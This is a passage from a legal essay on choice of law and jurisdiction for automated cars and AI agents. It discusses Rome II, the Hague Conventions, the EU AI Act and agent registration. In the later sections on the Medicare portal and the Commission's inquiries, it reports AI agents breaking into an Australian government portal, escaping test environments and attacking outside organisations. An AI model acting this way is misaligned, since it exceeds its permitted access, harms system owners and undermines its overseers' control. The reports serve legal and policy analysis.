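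A Spanish court would use the 1973 convention, which generally applies a country's law only if two facts connect the case to that country. The law of the victim's home, Ireland, applies if the manufacturer has its main business there or the victim acquired the product there. Neither is true in this case. Otherwise, the law of the place of injury, Spain, applies if the victim lives there, the manufacturer has its main business there or the victim acquired the product there. None of these is true either. The convention therefore applies the law of the manufacturer's main place of business, Sweden, unless the pedestrian chooses Spanish law as the law of the place of injury.

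| Defendant | Court | Instrument | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Portugal | Rome II, Article 4 | Spanish |
| Operator | Spain | 1971 convention | Spanish |
| Operator's insurer | Ireland | Rome II, Article 4 | Spanish |
| Manufacturer | Sweden | Rome II, Article 5 | Irish, if the company sells such taxis in Ireland |
| Manufacturer | Spain | 1973 convention | Swedish, or Spanish if the pedestrian prefers |

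So the pedestrian can choose among three different laws by deciding whom to sue and where. Lawyers use the term "forum shopping" for choosing a court because of the law it will apply.

The result is harder to predict if another company supplied the software. The 1971 convention excludes the liability of manufacturers, sellers and repairers of vehicles, but does not mention component makers. Lafuente Sánchez (2022), in *Compatibilidad del futuro régimen de responsabilidad civil en materia de inteligencia artificial*, concludes that the exclusion does not necessarily cover them. On that reading, a Spanish court would apply Spanish law to the software supplier under the 1971 convention, but would apply the 1973 convention to the car's manufacturer. Swierczynski and Żarnowiec extend the exclusion to component and software makers, which puts both companies under the 1973 convention. Their reading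 is more convincing because the 1973 convention expressly covers makers of component parts and it would be odd for two treaties to govern the same defect.

### Why Europe has two systems

Rome II was meant to make courts throughout the EU apply the same law to the same case. But Article 28 leaves in force the treaties on governing law that member states had already joined, unless only member states belong to them. Both Hague Conventions remain in force because they have members outside the EU, such as Switzerland, Morocco and Ukraine for the one on traffic accidents, and Norway and Serbia for the one on product liability. EU law could not simply cancel the obligations that member states owed to those countries.

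Thirteen EU states, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, apply the 1971 Hague Convention on traffic accidents, but only seven apply the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability. Austria and Belgium use a Hague Convention for claims against motorists and Rome II for claims against manufacturers, while Finland does the reverse. Germany, Italy and Sweden use Rome II for both. Denmark is not bound by Rome II.

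### How automation could change the governing law

Researchers usually attribute about 90% of road accidents to human error. If software takes over the driving, fewer victims will be able to blame a careless driver, and more will have reason to blame a defective product. Kadner Graziano therefore expects manufacturers and software suppliers to become more important defendants. The governing law would change with the defendant, even if the conflict rules stayed the same. The pedestrian's claim against the operator comes under Spanish law in every available court, but a claim against the manufacturer could come under Irish or Swedish law.

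How far this shift goes depends on the liability of the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it. Most European countries make the keeper pay for injuries without proof of fault and require the keeper to have insurance. A pedestrian who can collect from the keeper's insurer has little reason to hire engineers to find a software defect. The pedestrian can also sue the insurer in a court at home, which is usually not possible with the manufacturer. Kadner Graziano concludes that keepers and their insurers should remain the main source of compensation.

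Some victims would still do better by suing the manufacturer. In Ireland and England, where liability for traffic accidents depends on negligence, a passive user of a driverless car may not have been negligent and so may not be liable. Some countries' strict liability rules do not protect everyone in the car. A fixed scale of damages can also make another country's law attractive. If a car's software steers it into a wall and injures its owner, the only occupant, the owner may have nobody but the manufacturer to sue.

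Claims against manufacturers could also increase without victims noticing. After paying the pedestrian, the operator's insurer may try to recover the money from the Swedish company. The 1971 convention excludes such recourse claims, so Rome II can govern them even in Spain. Under Article 20 of Rome II, the law that made the first debtor liable also governs whether that debtor can recover from another. Spanish law could therefore govern whether the operator's side has a right of recourse, while Irish law governs whether the manufacturer was liable to the pedestrian. Large companies can afford lawyers to resolve this, but they would still pass the cost on to passengers through fares and premiums.

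### Proposals for a single set of rules

Kadner Graziano proposes adding a paragraph to Article 28 that would give Rome II priority over the conventions whenever the victim and the defendant both live in the EU. Swierczynski and Żarnowiec want at least this change, but would prefer to give Rome II full priority. Either change would make a Spanish court apply the same law to the manufacturer as a Swedish court does. Under Kadner Graziano's version, the conventions would still take priority if the pedestrian lived in Zurich instead of Cork.

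The main obstacle is political. Kadner Graziano accepts that the EU would have to renegotiate the reach of the 1971 convention, and the member states that belong to the conventions have been unwilling to leave them. A special EU regulation on automated driving might avoid new negotiations, because Article 15 of each convention gives way to other conventions "in special fields" and one could argue that an EU regulation counts by analogy. But a regulation is not a convention, and the countries outside the EU never agreed to treat it as one.

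Swierczynski and Żarnowiec oppose a special rule for driverless cars because they want conflict rules to stay neutral between technologies. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2018), in *The Rise of Self-Driving Cars*, also find that the existing rules can handle these vehicles and that the Hague Conventions prevent uniform results. Rejecting a special rule seems right, because many cars will switch between human and automated driving, and a court would have to work out who or what was in control before it knew which law to apply.

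Swierczynski and Żarnowiec also reject copying the 1971 convention's rules into Rome II. Doing so would make every court apply the same law, but it would keep the complicated exceptions based on where a vehicle is registered. They argue that registration is a proxy for the home of the driver or owner and so favours that side. They prefer the law of the place of the accident, partly because recourse claims are simpler when one law applies to everyone who may be liable. But they also endorse Article 5 for manufacturers, which usually leads to the law of the victim's home. Their scheme therefore loses the advantage of a single law in the cases where automation makes recourse most likely.

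Another proposal would let the law of the place of the accident decide who is liable and the law of the victim's home country decide the amount. The European Parliament suggested this during the Rome II negotiations, but the Commission and the Council opposed it. Swierczynski and Żarnowiec object that defendants should not have to reckon with many foreign laws. This objection is fair for a private motorist but weaker for a company that sells cars throughout Europe and already faces the laws of its victims' countries under Article 5. Under a partial compromise in Rome II's preamble, courts assessing a traffic victim's injuries should consider the actual cost of care in the victim's home country.

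Kadner Graziano also proposes that a victim's claim should expire only when the time limits of both the governing law and the victim's home country have passed. In the Badajoz case, this would give the pedestrian two years to claim against the operator instead of one. That is a modest extension for someone who must find out, in a foreign language, whether a sensor, a map or a missed update caused the crash. Manufacturers would have to keep their files open for different periods depending on where victims live, but they already operate under different national limits.

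The other proposal would require manufacturers of automated cars to carry insurance for traffic victims, and would allow victims to sue the insurer directly and bring claims in their home courts. Motor insurers already work under such rules. But compulsory cover and lawsuits in any of 27 countries could be expensive for a small software supplier. Swierczynski and Żarnowiec also warn that putting all the liability on producers would discourage innovation. Limiting the duty to the manufacturer of the finished car would largely answer this objection, because that company could recover costs from its suppliers by contract.

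### The EU's liability reforms

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk systems liable even if they were not at fault. Lafuente Sánchez names automated vehicles and drones as likely examples of such systems. Other AI systems would have come under a fault-based rule.

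The draft handled cross-border cases worse than Rome II does. It applied where AI caused harm on EU territory and had no exception for parties who live in the same country or have a closer connection elsewhere. It would not have covered a high-risk system operated from Freiburg that hurt someone in Basel, so the court would have applied Rome II. For fault-based claims, the draft set the conditions of liability but took time limits and the amount of compensation from the national law of the place of harm. A court would then have had to apply time limits that a national parliament had written for other claims to a new EU form of liability.

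The Commission did not adopt this plan. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In 2024, the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace one from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old directive defined products as movable goods and electricity, so lawyers disagreed about whether software counted, both under the directive and under Article 5 of Rome II. The new directive expressly includes software, which strengthens the case for reading Article 5 the same way. It also makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective,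 or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive does not determine whether Irish, Swedish or Spanish law applies. But all three must now contain nearly the same conditions for a manufacturer's liability, so the choice has less effect on whether the pedestrian wins. It still affects how much the pedestrian receives, because national law sets the amount, including any compensation for pain and suffering.

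Courts will have to apply both directives for years to come. If the Swedish company placed the taxi on the market in November 2026, the 1985 rules still govern a defect in the car. If the company sends it a faulty update in January 2027, the pedestrian could argue that the update is a new product and falls under the new rules, even though the car does not.

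## Where an online agent acts

The taxi in Badajoz was in one place when it hit the pedestrian, so a court could at least start from Spanish law. An AI agent has no comparable place. In the case of the user in Lyon who asks an agent to sell inherited Nazi medals, suppose a laboratory in San Francisco developed the agent, a company in Dublin offers it to customers, a server in Oregon runs it, and a company in Texas owns the auction site. People in France may come across the listing and find it deeply offensive. The agent posts the listing once, but a lawmaker could locate that act in any of these places.

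### The server

A server is a physical machine, so the state where it is located can inspect it, seize it or cut its power. None of the other locations gives a state such direct control over a running agent.

The server is also the easiest location to manipulate. An operator who dislikes Oregon's law can rent the same computing power in Finland within minutes, and the user won't notice. Cloud companies also shift work between data centres automatically, depending on where they have spare capacity. If the agent ran in Oregon while writing the listing, in Finland while checking prices and in Singapore while answering a bidder, a rule based on server location would apply three laws to one sale, and the company in Dublin might not know which ones. A state can use the server's location to stop an agent, but that location is a poor basis for deciding which rules the operator should have followed.

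### The developer and the deploying company

The developer trains the model, builds in its safeguards and can correct a fault for every user at once. Its staff and assets are much harder to move than its computing work, so its home state has power over it. But if the law of the developer's home state governed everything its agents did, the few countries with leading laboratories would write the rules for everyone else. Applying that law also works badly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. If someone in Manila retrains a model from Hangzhou and uses it to defraud pensioners in Leeds, the case for applying Chinese law to the fraud is weak.

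The company that deploys the agent decides which tools it can use, takes the customers' money and holds the logs. It is usually the operator, so its home country is a natural place to assign legal duties. A company can cheaply change which country that is by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere, much as a shipowner can choose a flag of convenience. Courts can limit this by looking at where real business activity takes place. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, Google argued that its American parent alone ran the search engine. The EU's Court of Justice still applied EU data protection law, because Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that made the search engine profitable.

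Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a published model at home, so some agents have no deploying company and their user is the operator.

### The user

The user gives the instruction, benefits from the result and probably knows their home country's law better than any other country's. A user can fake their location by routing their connection through another country, but a home address and a payment card are harder to fake.

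Users also travel. Someone could start an agent in Lyon and fly to Tokyo while it negotiates with bidders for three days. If the user's physical location determined the governing law, that law would change during the negotiation even though the agent was doing nothing different. Using the law of the country where the user habitually lives would avoid this. But the user's law cannot be the only one that applies, because a user in a country with no law against hacking could then lawfully send an agent into computers anywhere.

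### The website and the people affected

A website resembles the place of an accident because its owner did not choose the visitor, and the agent's operator can pick a different website but cannot change where it is located. That location can still be unclear, because the owner, the main server and the copies that speed up delivery may be in different countries. The owner's place of business is usually the best location to use.

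An agent looking for a cheap coffee machine might visit 400 shops in 30 countries within an hour. Its operator cannot study 30 legal systems first. A reasonable rule would apply the law of a shop's country once the agent logs in, buys something or changes data there, but would treat reading a public page as too slight a contact.

The location of the people affected is the hardest to manipulate, and a state has good reason to protect its residents. But operators often cannot foresee who those people will be. If an agent publishes a false accusation against a dentist in Cork, most of the harm occurs in Ireland, though every country where someone reads it could claim that some harm occurred there.

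### Effects and targeting

States already regulate foreign websites, mainly through two tests, effects and targeting. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) observes that the requirement of a substantial effect is vague and hardly limits states in practice. California's main privacy statute, for example, protects only Californians but binds businesses in other countries. Under that statute, a website collects personal information just by recording a Californian visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

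The targeting test is narrower, applying a state's law only if the business aimed at people there, for example by using their language or currency. In practice, according to Baker McKenzie, companies often concentrate on obeying the laws of places where they seek customers or own assets, because enforcement is more likely there.

Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses more than one location to decide when the law applies. The law covers personal data that a company processes in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens, so a company in Dublin cannot avoid it by using a server in Oregon. It also covers companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A website does not count as such an offer just because people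 in the EU can open it.

An agent's activity can fall outside these tests. Suppose a landlord in Dallas asks an agent to look into a prospective tenant who lives in Lyon, and the agent collects old posts and court records. The landlord is not offering anything to people in the EU as a group, and a single search is probably not monitoring. The tenant could suffer a real loss of privacy without the GDPR applying to the landlord.

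Even where the regulation clearly applies, collecting a fine abroad is difficult. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs. The French authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act reaches even further. It covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use AI systems. It also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This stops a company in Munich from avoiding the rules by having a contractor in Bangalore run its recruitment software and send back a shortlist. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that Article 2 could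 also cover an American laboratory that runs an unreleased research system in the United States and shares the results with staff in Europe.

Read literally, the clause covers a Brazilian company whose agent emails an offer to a supplier in Porto, if the supplier relies on the offer. The act's preamble is narrower, because it refers to output *intended* for use in the EU. Even if the act applies, it imposes few duties for an ordinary purchasing agent, mainly to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

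Targeting is harder to apply when an agent chooses which websites to use. A company that translates its online shop into French has decided to seek French customers. But an operator who asks an agent for information about medical spending may have no country in mind, and the agent may choose an Australian website. If only the operator's choices count, Australia has no claim based on targeting. It would be better to treat the agent's choices as the operator's, at least when the agent does more than read public pages, because the operator decided to let it choose.

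### Geo-blocking and worldwide orders

Yahoo told the Paris court in 2000 that it could not reliably determine which visitors to its American auction site were in France. Three experts appointed by the court estimated that IP addresses would identify about 70% of French visitors, and that asking visitors to declare their nationality would bring the figure close to 90%. The judge noted that Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that.

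Blocking visitors by location, now called geo-blocking, lets one website follow different laws for different visitors. Yahoo instead banned Nazi items from its auctions altogether in January 2001. It also asked an American court to declare the French order unenforceable. It won at first on free speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling the free speech question.

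*Google v. CNIL* concerned whether an order to remove search results can apply worldwide. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted Google to remove these results worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions and offered to block them for people searching from the requester's country. CNIL fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

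The Court of Justice sided mostly with Google in 2019. EU law requires a search engine to remove the results from its versions for all member states, and to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. It does not require removal worldwide, because many countries do not recognise a right to have results removed, or balance it differently against access to information. But the court said EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority may order it after weighing the interests involved. Nine days later, the court ruled that EU law also does not forbid worldwide orders to remove defamatory posts from Facebook.

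Supporters of worldwide removal orders argue that people can get around geo-blocks, and that material can damage a person's reputation wherever it is read. Opponents reply that if France can have a page removed worldwide, so can a government that jails its critics. The opponents are right about most material, but a worldwide order makes more sense for things that are illegal almost everywhere, such as stolen passwords.

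AI agents create a new way around blocks based on a visitor's location. If the agent from Lyon opens the auction site through its server in Oregon, the visit appears to come from the United States, and the site shows the pages it blocks in France. The user has not tried to evade the block and may not know about it. An agent could tell each website its user's country, but this would disclose the user's country to every site it visits, and each site's owner would have to trust the agent's operator to report it truthfully.

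### Contracts that an agent makes

People who make a contract have more freedom to choose the governing law than people involved in an accident. Article 3 of the EU's Rome I Regulation, which covers most contracts, lets the parties choose any country's law, even one with no connection to the deal. If they don't choose, the law of the seller's home country usually governs a sale of goods. For an auction, the law of the country where the auction takes place applies if that place can be determined, which is doubtful for a website.

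Article 6 limits this freedom for consumers. If a business operates in the consumer's country or directs its activities there, a choice of foreign law cannot deprive consumers of protections in their home country's law that the parties may not waive. For example, if the auction site's terms choose Texas law but the site has a French version and seeks customers in France, the user in Lyon keeps these protections under French consumer law in a dispute with the site.

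This protection depends on where the business seeks customers, so an agent could cause its user to lose the protection. A person in Lyon who shops online mostly finds sellers that advertise in France. An agent told to find the lowest price might buy from a small shop in Oregon that has never sought a French customer. The shop's choice of Oregon law would then apply without the limit in Article 6. An agent that shops for consumers should warn them before making such a purchase.

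These rules assume that the user, not the software, is a party to the contract. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whose article Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, argues that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In common law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The legal agent owes loyalty to the other person, the principal, and can be liable for losses. Software that can work without supervision is still not a person, cannot consent and has no assets to pay with.

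DeMott would still borrow one idea from agency law. Under it, a company that presents software to the public as acting on its behalf might be bound by what the software appears to have authority to do. Mik doubts this is necessary, because the user of a tool is already responsible for it. Customers may not even see the company and its software as separate parties. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website.

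Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful. If a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, the law of human agents offers ways to think about how much discretion the software has and when it should report back. This is compatible with DeMott's classification, since an engineer can build the duties of a good agent into a tool. DeMott warns that courts that call software an "agent" might also apply other parts of agency law to it. For example, the law can deem principals to know what their agents know, so a user could be deemed to know everything the software had read.

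DeMott's view also simplifies the choice of law. Rome I does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal. France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Argentina decide that question under a 1978 Hague convention, which generally applies the law of the agent's place of business. Software has no place of business, so if it were treated as a legal agent, courts would again have to decide where it is located. If it is a tool, the court can treat the user as the party to the contract and apply the ordinary rules.

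### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Telecompaper reported in *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that the government found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

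OpenAI was the developer, the deploying company and the user, so all three were in the United States. The website was Australian, and so were the people with the most direct interest in its security. Australia based its response on what happened to its own system. The prime minister ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. An OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

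Information Age mentions no statute as the basis for these steps. Australia could examine its own portal without a law that reaches abroad, but it would need one to punish OpenAI. Its federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies if the result occurs in Australia, even if the person responsible acts abroad. Proving fault would be harder, because the person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. A request for research on medical spending shows neither intent nor knowledge. Prosecutors could try to show that OpenAI's corporate culture tolerated such intrusions, since Australian law accepts that as a form of corporate fault.

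Australia's dispute with OpenAI was mostly about delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A duty to notify the affected state within a fixed time would be a good place to start, because a state cannot assert any kind of jurisdiction over an intrusion it does not know about.

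### The European Commission's inquiries

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 2 August the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it first used them later that month. It demanded information from leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

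One argument for the Commission's power is that a model's effects in the EU make the act enforceable. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face is an American platform, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but the breach also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

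Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the act excludes testing and development. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape counts as the company putting it into service.

Scannell has the better reading on this point. Article 2 does not list an effect on the EU market as a reason for the act to apply. The clause on output "used in the Union" also fits badly, since a customer whose data an intruder reaches has not used the intruder's output. The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in does not meet that definition, because nobody intended the system to be used for it.

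The Commission has a better argument based on the market. A company that sells its most powerful models in the EU must assess and reduce their systemic risks. Pistillo notes that this duty covers a model's whole life, including development before release. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Careless testing in San Francisco could then breach this duty if the company sells the model in Paris, wherever the escaped agent went.

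This argument is weaker if the company never releases the model in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the act could still apply if staff in the company's European offices use the model, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. But Pistillo acknowledges that whether the act applies to internal use is still an open question.

The facts are also unsettled. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

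American authorities can establish territorial jurisdiction more easily, since the company and the platform are both American. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Bot Mutiny lists both the demand and the lawsuit.

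### Registering agents to a state

Every candidate location has weaknesses, so a state could create a new one by registering agents as it registers ships. The state of registration would set safety requirements, inspect the operator and answer to other states for its conduct. The agent would present a registration number to the websites it visits.

Several proposals would make agents easier to trace or insure, but none would give them a nationality whose law they carry abroad. In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed registries that would certify software agents, charge premiums based on their risk and pay for harm they caused. In 2017 the European Parliament called for an EU register of certain advanced robots, which it defined as having a physical body. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for AI agents, and Kolt also argues for new infrastructure to make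 agents visible.

The best argument for registration is that it would give everyone a fixed point of contact for each agent. The company in Texas could find out who was responsible for the agent listing the medals without knowing which server ran it. A victim would know where to complain, and the state of registration could require insurance before the agent caused any harm. Operators would also benefit, because their agents could follow one set of design and testing rules everywhere. If the Medicare agent had carried a registration number that it could not remove, Australian officials might have traced the intrusion in June instead of waiting for an email in September.

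Ships follow their flag state's law mainly because they sail through waters that no state owns. The internet has no equivalent of the high seas, since servers, users and website owners are normally in some state's territory. Letting the law of an agent's state of registration displace those states' laws would remove protection they already provide. An agent's flag would also be easier to change than a ship's, since its operator could re-register it overnight. A lenient state could register millions of agents without the means to inspect them.

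It is also unclear what the register would list. A ship is one object, but an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent for ten minutes, change their instructions and delete them. Criminals would not register, so websites would have to turn away unregistered agents. That would require telling agents apart from people, and could force people to prove their identity just to read a page.

Registering operators would avoid much of this difficulty. The EU already registers the operators of most small drones, so someone who owns several needs only one operator number. An operator of AI agents could receive a digital credential that every copy of an agent presents when it logs in, buys something or changes data, but not when it reads a public page. The registering state could supervise the operator, while the laws protecting the website and the people affected would still apply.

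## When two countries' rules cannot both be obeyed

The laws of France, Ireland and the United States could all apply to a single listing in the sale of the medals. An operator in that position is safest if it satisfies all of them, which is usually possible. Occasionally it is not, and the connecting factors described so far don't help, because two states have good claims and their rules are incompatible.

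### What counts as a true conflict

Each state forbids some actions and requires others. An action satisfies a state's rules if the state does not forbid it and it meets every requirement the state imposes. Let A be the set of actions available to the operator at a given moment, including doing nothing. Let P₁ and P₂ be the actions in A that satisfy the rules of the first and second state. The operator can obey both states if at least one action belongs to both P₁ and P₂. There is a true conflict if no action belongs to both, although each state's rules can be satisfied separately. (If P₁ were empty, the first state would be demanding the impossible, whatever the second state said.)

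An "action" here means a whole course of conduct, such as flying to the border, turning round and landing at home. Different speed limits on either side of a border therefore never conflict, because a car can obey one and then the other.

Many rules differ without conflicting. The IMO's code calls for crewless ships to keep their logs for at least 30 days. Suppose a coastal state required operators to delete images of its harbours within 60 days. An operator that deletes the images after 45 days satisfies both rules.

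In other cases, an operator can obey two bans only by staying out of one of the countries. Suppose one country forbids drones to fly with their identification transmitters off, while its neighbour reserves that radio frequency for its army and forbids drones to fly with the transmitters on. If the pilot can turn the transmitter on or off only while the drone is on the ground, no flight across the border is legal. But neither country requires the trip, so the operator can obey both by flying on only one side. It loses some business but does not face a true conflict.

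A true conflict usually arises only when at least one country's rules require an action. Suppose a shipping line uses an AI agent to handle bookings. One country forbids carriers from moving goods for a manufacturer on its sanctions list, and another forbids them from refusing goods because of that list. If the line has already agreed to carry the manufacturer's goods, the agent breaks the first country's law by going ahead and the second country's law by cancelling because of the list.

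The shipping group Ocean Network Express faced something close to this conflict when it refused to perform a contract to carry products made by the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision, because of concerns about American export controls. The Shanghai Maritime Court held that the refusal violated China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and awarded damages, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026). The customer was a Hong Kong company, the carrier was Singaporean, and the parties had chosen Singapore law, but the court held that they could not contract out of the Chinese statute.

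The carrier probably did not face a true conflict. According to Morrison Foerster, the American list requires a licence to send controlled items *to* Hikvision's parent company. But American law may not have forbidden carrying the company's own products to a customer. If so, the carrier could have obeyed both countries, and it broke Chinese law by being more cautious than American law required. An AI agent that rejected every booking containing a listed name could make the same mistake thousands of times.

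Another near-conflict comes from China, which since 5 August 2026 has prohibited people and organisations within the country from dealing with the Responsible Business Alliance, an American body whose platform many companies use to audit Chinese suppliers. Foreign customers, and sometimes foreign authorities, still expect such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026). But a customer's expectation is not a legal duty, and another auditor may be able to supply the evidence. The rules would truly conflict only if a foreign law required an audit by that particular body and the company could not avoid that law.

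These disputes may become more common. In November, American agencies warned that China could penalise companies for following US sanctions and export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026).

### Why stopping is not always neutral

A machine facing two incompatible rules can often avoid breaking either by not setting off. Once it is moving, it has fewer options and stopping may no longer work, so a journey that began without a true conflict can run into one.

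Suppose a drone has enough battery to fly for 30 minutes at 60 km/h. It is heading for a town 22 km away, across a border 18 km from its starting point. Ignoring wind and reserves, it can return home from up to 15 km out. When it is 16 km out, the neighbouring country closes its airspace. The drone is now above a nature reserve where its own country forbids landing, so it must either break that rule or enter the closed airspace. If it hovers, its battery will eventually run out and it will fall into the reserve. The operator could have obeyed both countries' rules by not launching the drone.

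Stopping can also itself be an offence or a danger. A freighter that halts in a foreign territorial sea to wait for legal advice may lose its right of innocent passage, because passage must be continuous. A freighter that moves away from a sinking dinghy may breach the duty to rescue.

Software can have the same problem. Suppose an AI agent cancels its user's travel insurance to buy a cheaper policy abroad, then finds that the foreign insurer is not allowed to sell to residents of the user's country. If the agent stops there, the user is uninsured. It should have checked both countries' rules before cancelling anything, or bought the new policy first. An operator should look for conflicts before the last point at which the system can still turn back safely. For the drone, that point is 15 km out, not at the border.

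### Following the strictest rule

One simple policy is to find the strictest rule of any country involved and follow it everywhere. This works for many safety limits, and no judge has to choose between the countries' rules. If one country allows delivery robots to travel at up to 6 km/h on pavements and its neighbour allows 10, a robot that never exceeds 6 is legal in both. Every speed that the first country permits is also legal in the second, so P₁ lies inside P₂.

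The policy assumes that rules can be ranked on one scale, but the rules for the ship's logs cannot. A rule to delete images within 60 days is strict about privacy, and a rule to keep them for at least 30 days is strict about investigating accidents. Neither is stricter overall. The operator could sensibly apply the strictest limit in each direction and keep the images for between 30 and 60 days, but that satisfies both rules without ranking them. It also becomes impossible if the coastal state shortens its deletion deadline to 20 days.

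The policy also fails when one state requires what the other forbids, because obeying the stricter rule then breaks the other one. Giving bans priority over duties, the usual reply, would let a state win a conflict by redrafting its statute, because lawmakers can word the same rule either way. A duty to carry goods, for example, is also a ban on refusing them. This priority would also make a system in doubt hold back, which can be the more harmful choice, as it would be for the people in the dinghy.

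The most serious objection is that the policy lets the most restrictive country set the rules for everyone. An AI agent that answers history questions in 40 countries would have to avoid every subject that any of them bans. Yahoo did something similar when it removed Nazi items from its auctions for Americans as well as for the French.

Defenders can answer that only states with a genuine connection to the particular act should count. This helps a great deal with a delivery across one border, which may involve only two such states, but less with a web page read everywhere. Geo-blocking can reduce the problem for some websites. Defenders can also answer that companies often adopt the strictest standard voluntarily, because making one product is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the standard comes from the EU. But a company can abandon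 a voluntary standard in a country where it does more harm than good, which it could not do if the law made the policy compulsory.

Following the strictest rule is a good default for speeds, weights and distances, where doing less than another country allows means losing a few minutes or a little money. But it works badly for speech and trade, where people can lose a great deal because of a law made by a government they had no part in choosing.

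### *Hartford Fire* and foreign permission

American antitrust law reaches a similar result when another country permits what the United States forbids. In the 1980s, London reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, allegedly agreed to refuse cover for certain policies sold in the United States. American states sued, claiming this had driven the policies off the market. The reinsurers replied that their conduct was consistent with British law and that Parliament had set up its own system for regulating them. The British government supported them.

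In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let antitrust claims against London reinsurers proceed. American antitrust law covers foreign conduct that was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States and did. The majority left open whether a court may ever decline to apply that law out of comity, or respect for other states' laws and interests. It found no true conflict to justify doing so, because British law did not require anything that American law prohibited. The reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making the agreement they were accused of making.

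Justice Scalia called this view of conflict "breathtakingly broad" in a dissent. In conflict-of-laws doctrine, two laws conflict whenever they would decide a dispute differently, even if a person could comply with both. Scalia would first have asked whether applying American law was reasonable, given where the conduct took place, who the defendants were and how strong each country's interest was. He would have dismissed the claims because the companies and most of their conduct were British.

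The majority's definition of conflict is right for an operator who wants to know whether any legal option remains, but it does not show that the United States should regulate London reinsurance. If one country's permission never conflicts with another's ban, the ban always prevails, and two countries with different bans can together forbid most of an industry's business. Scalia's question about which country should regulate the conduct is still worth asking when the operator can obey both countries' rules.

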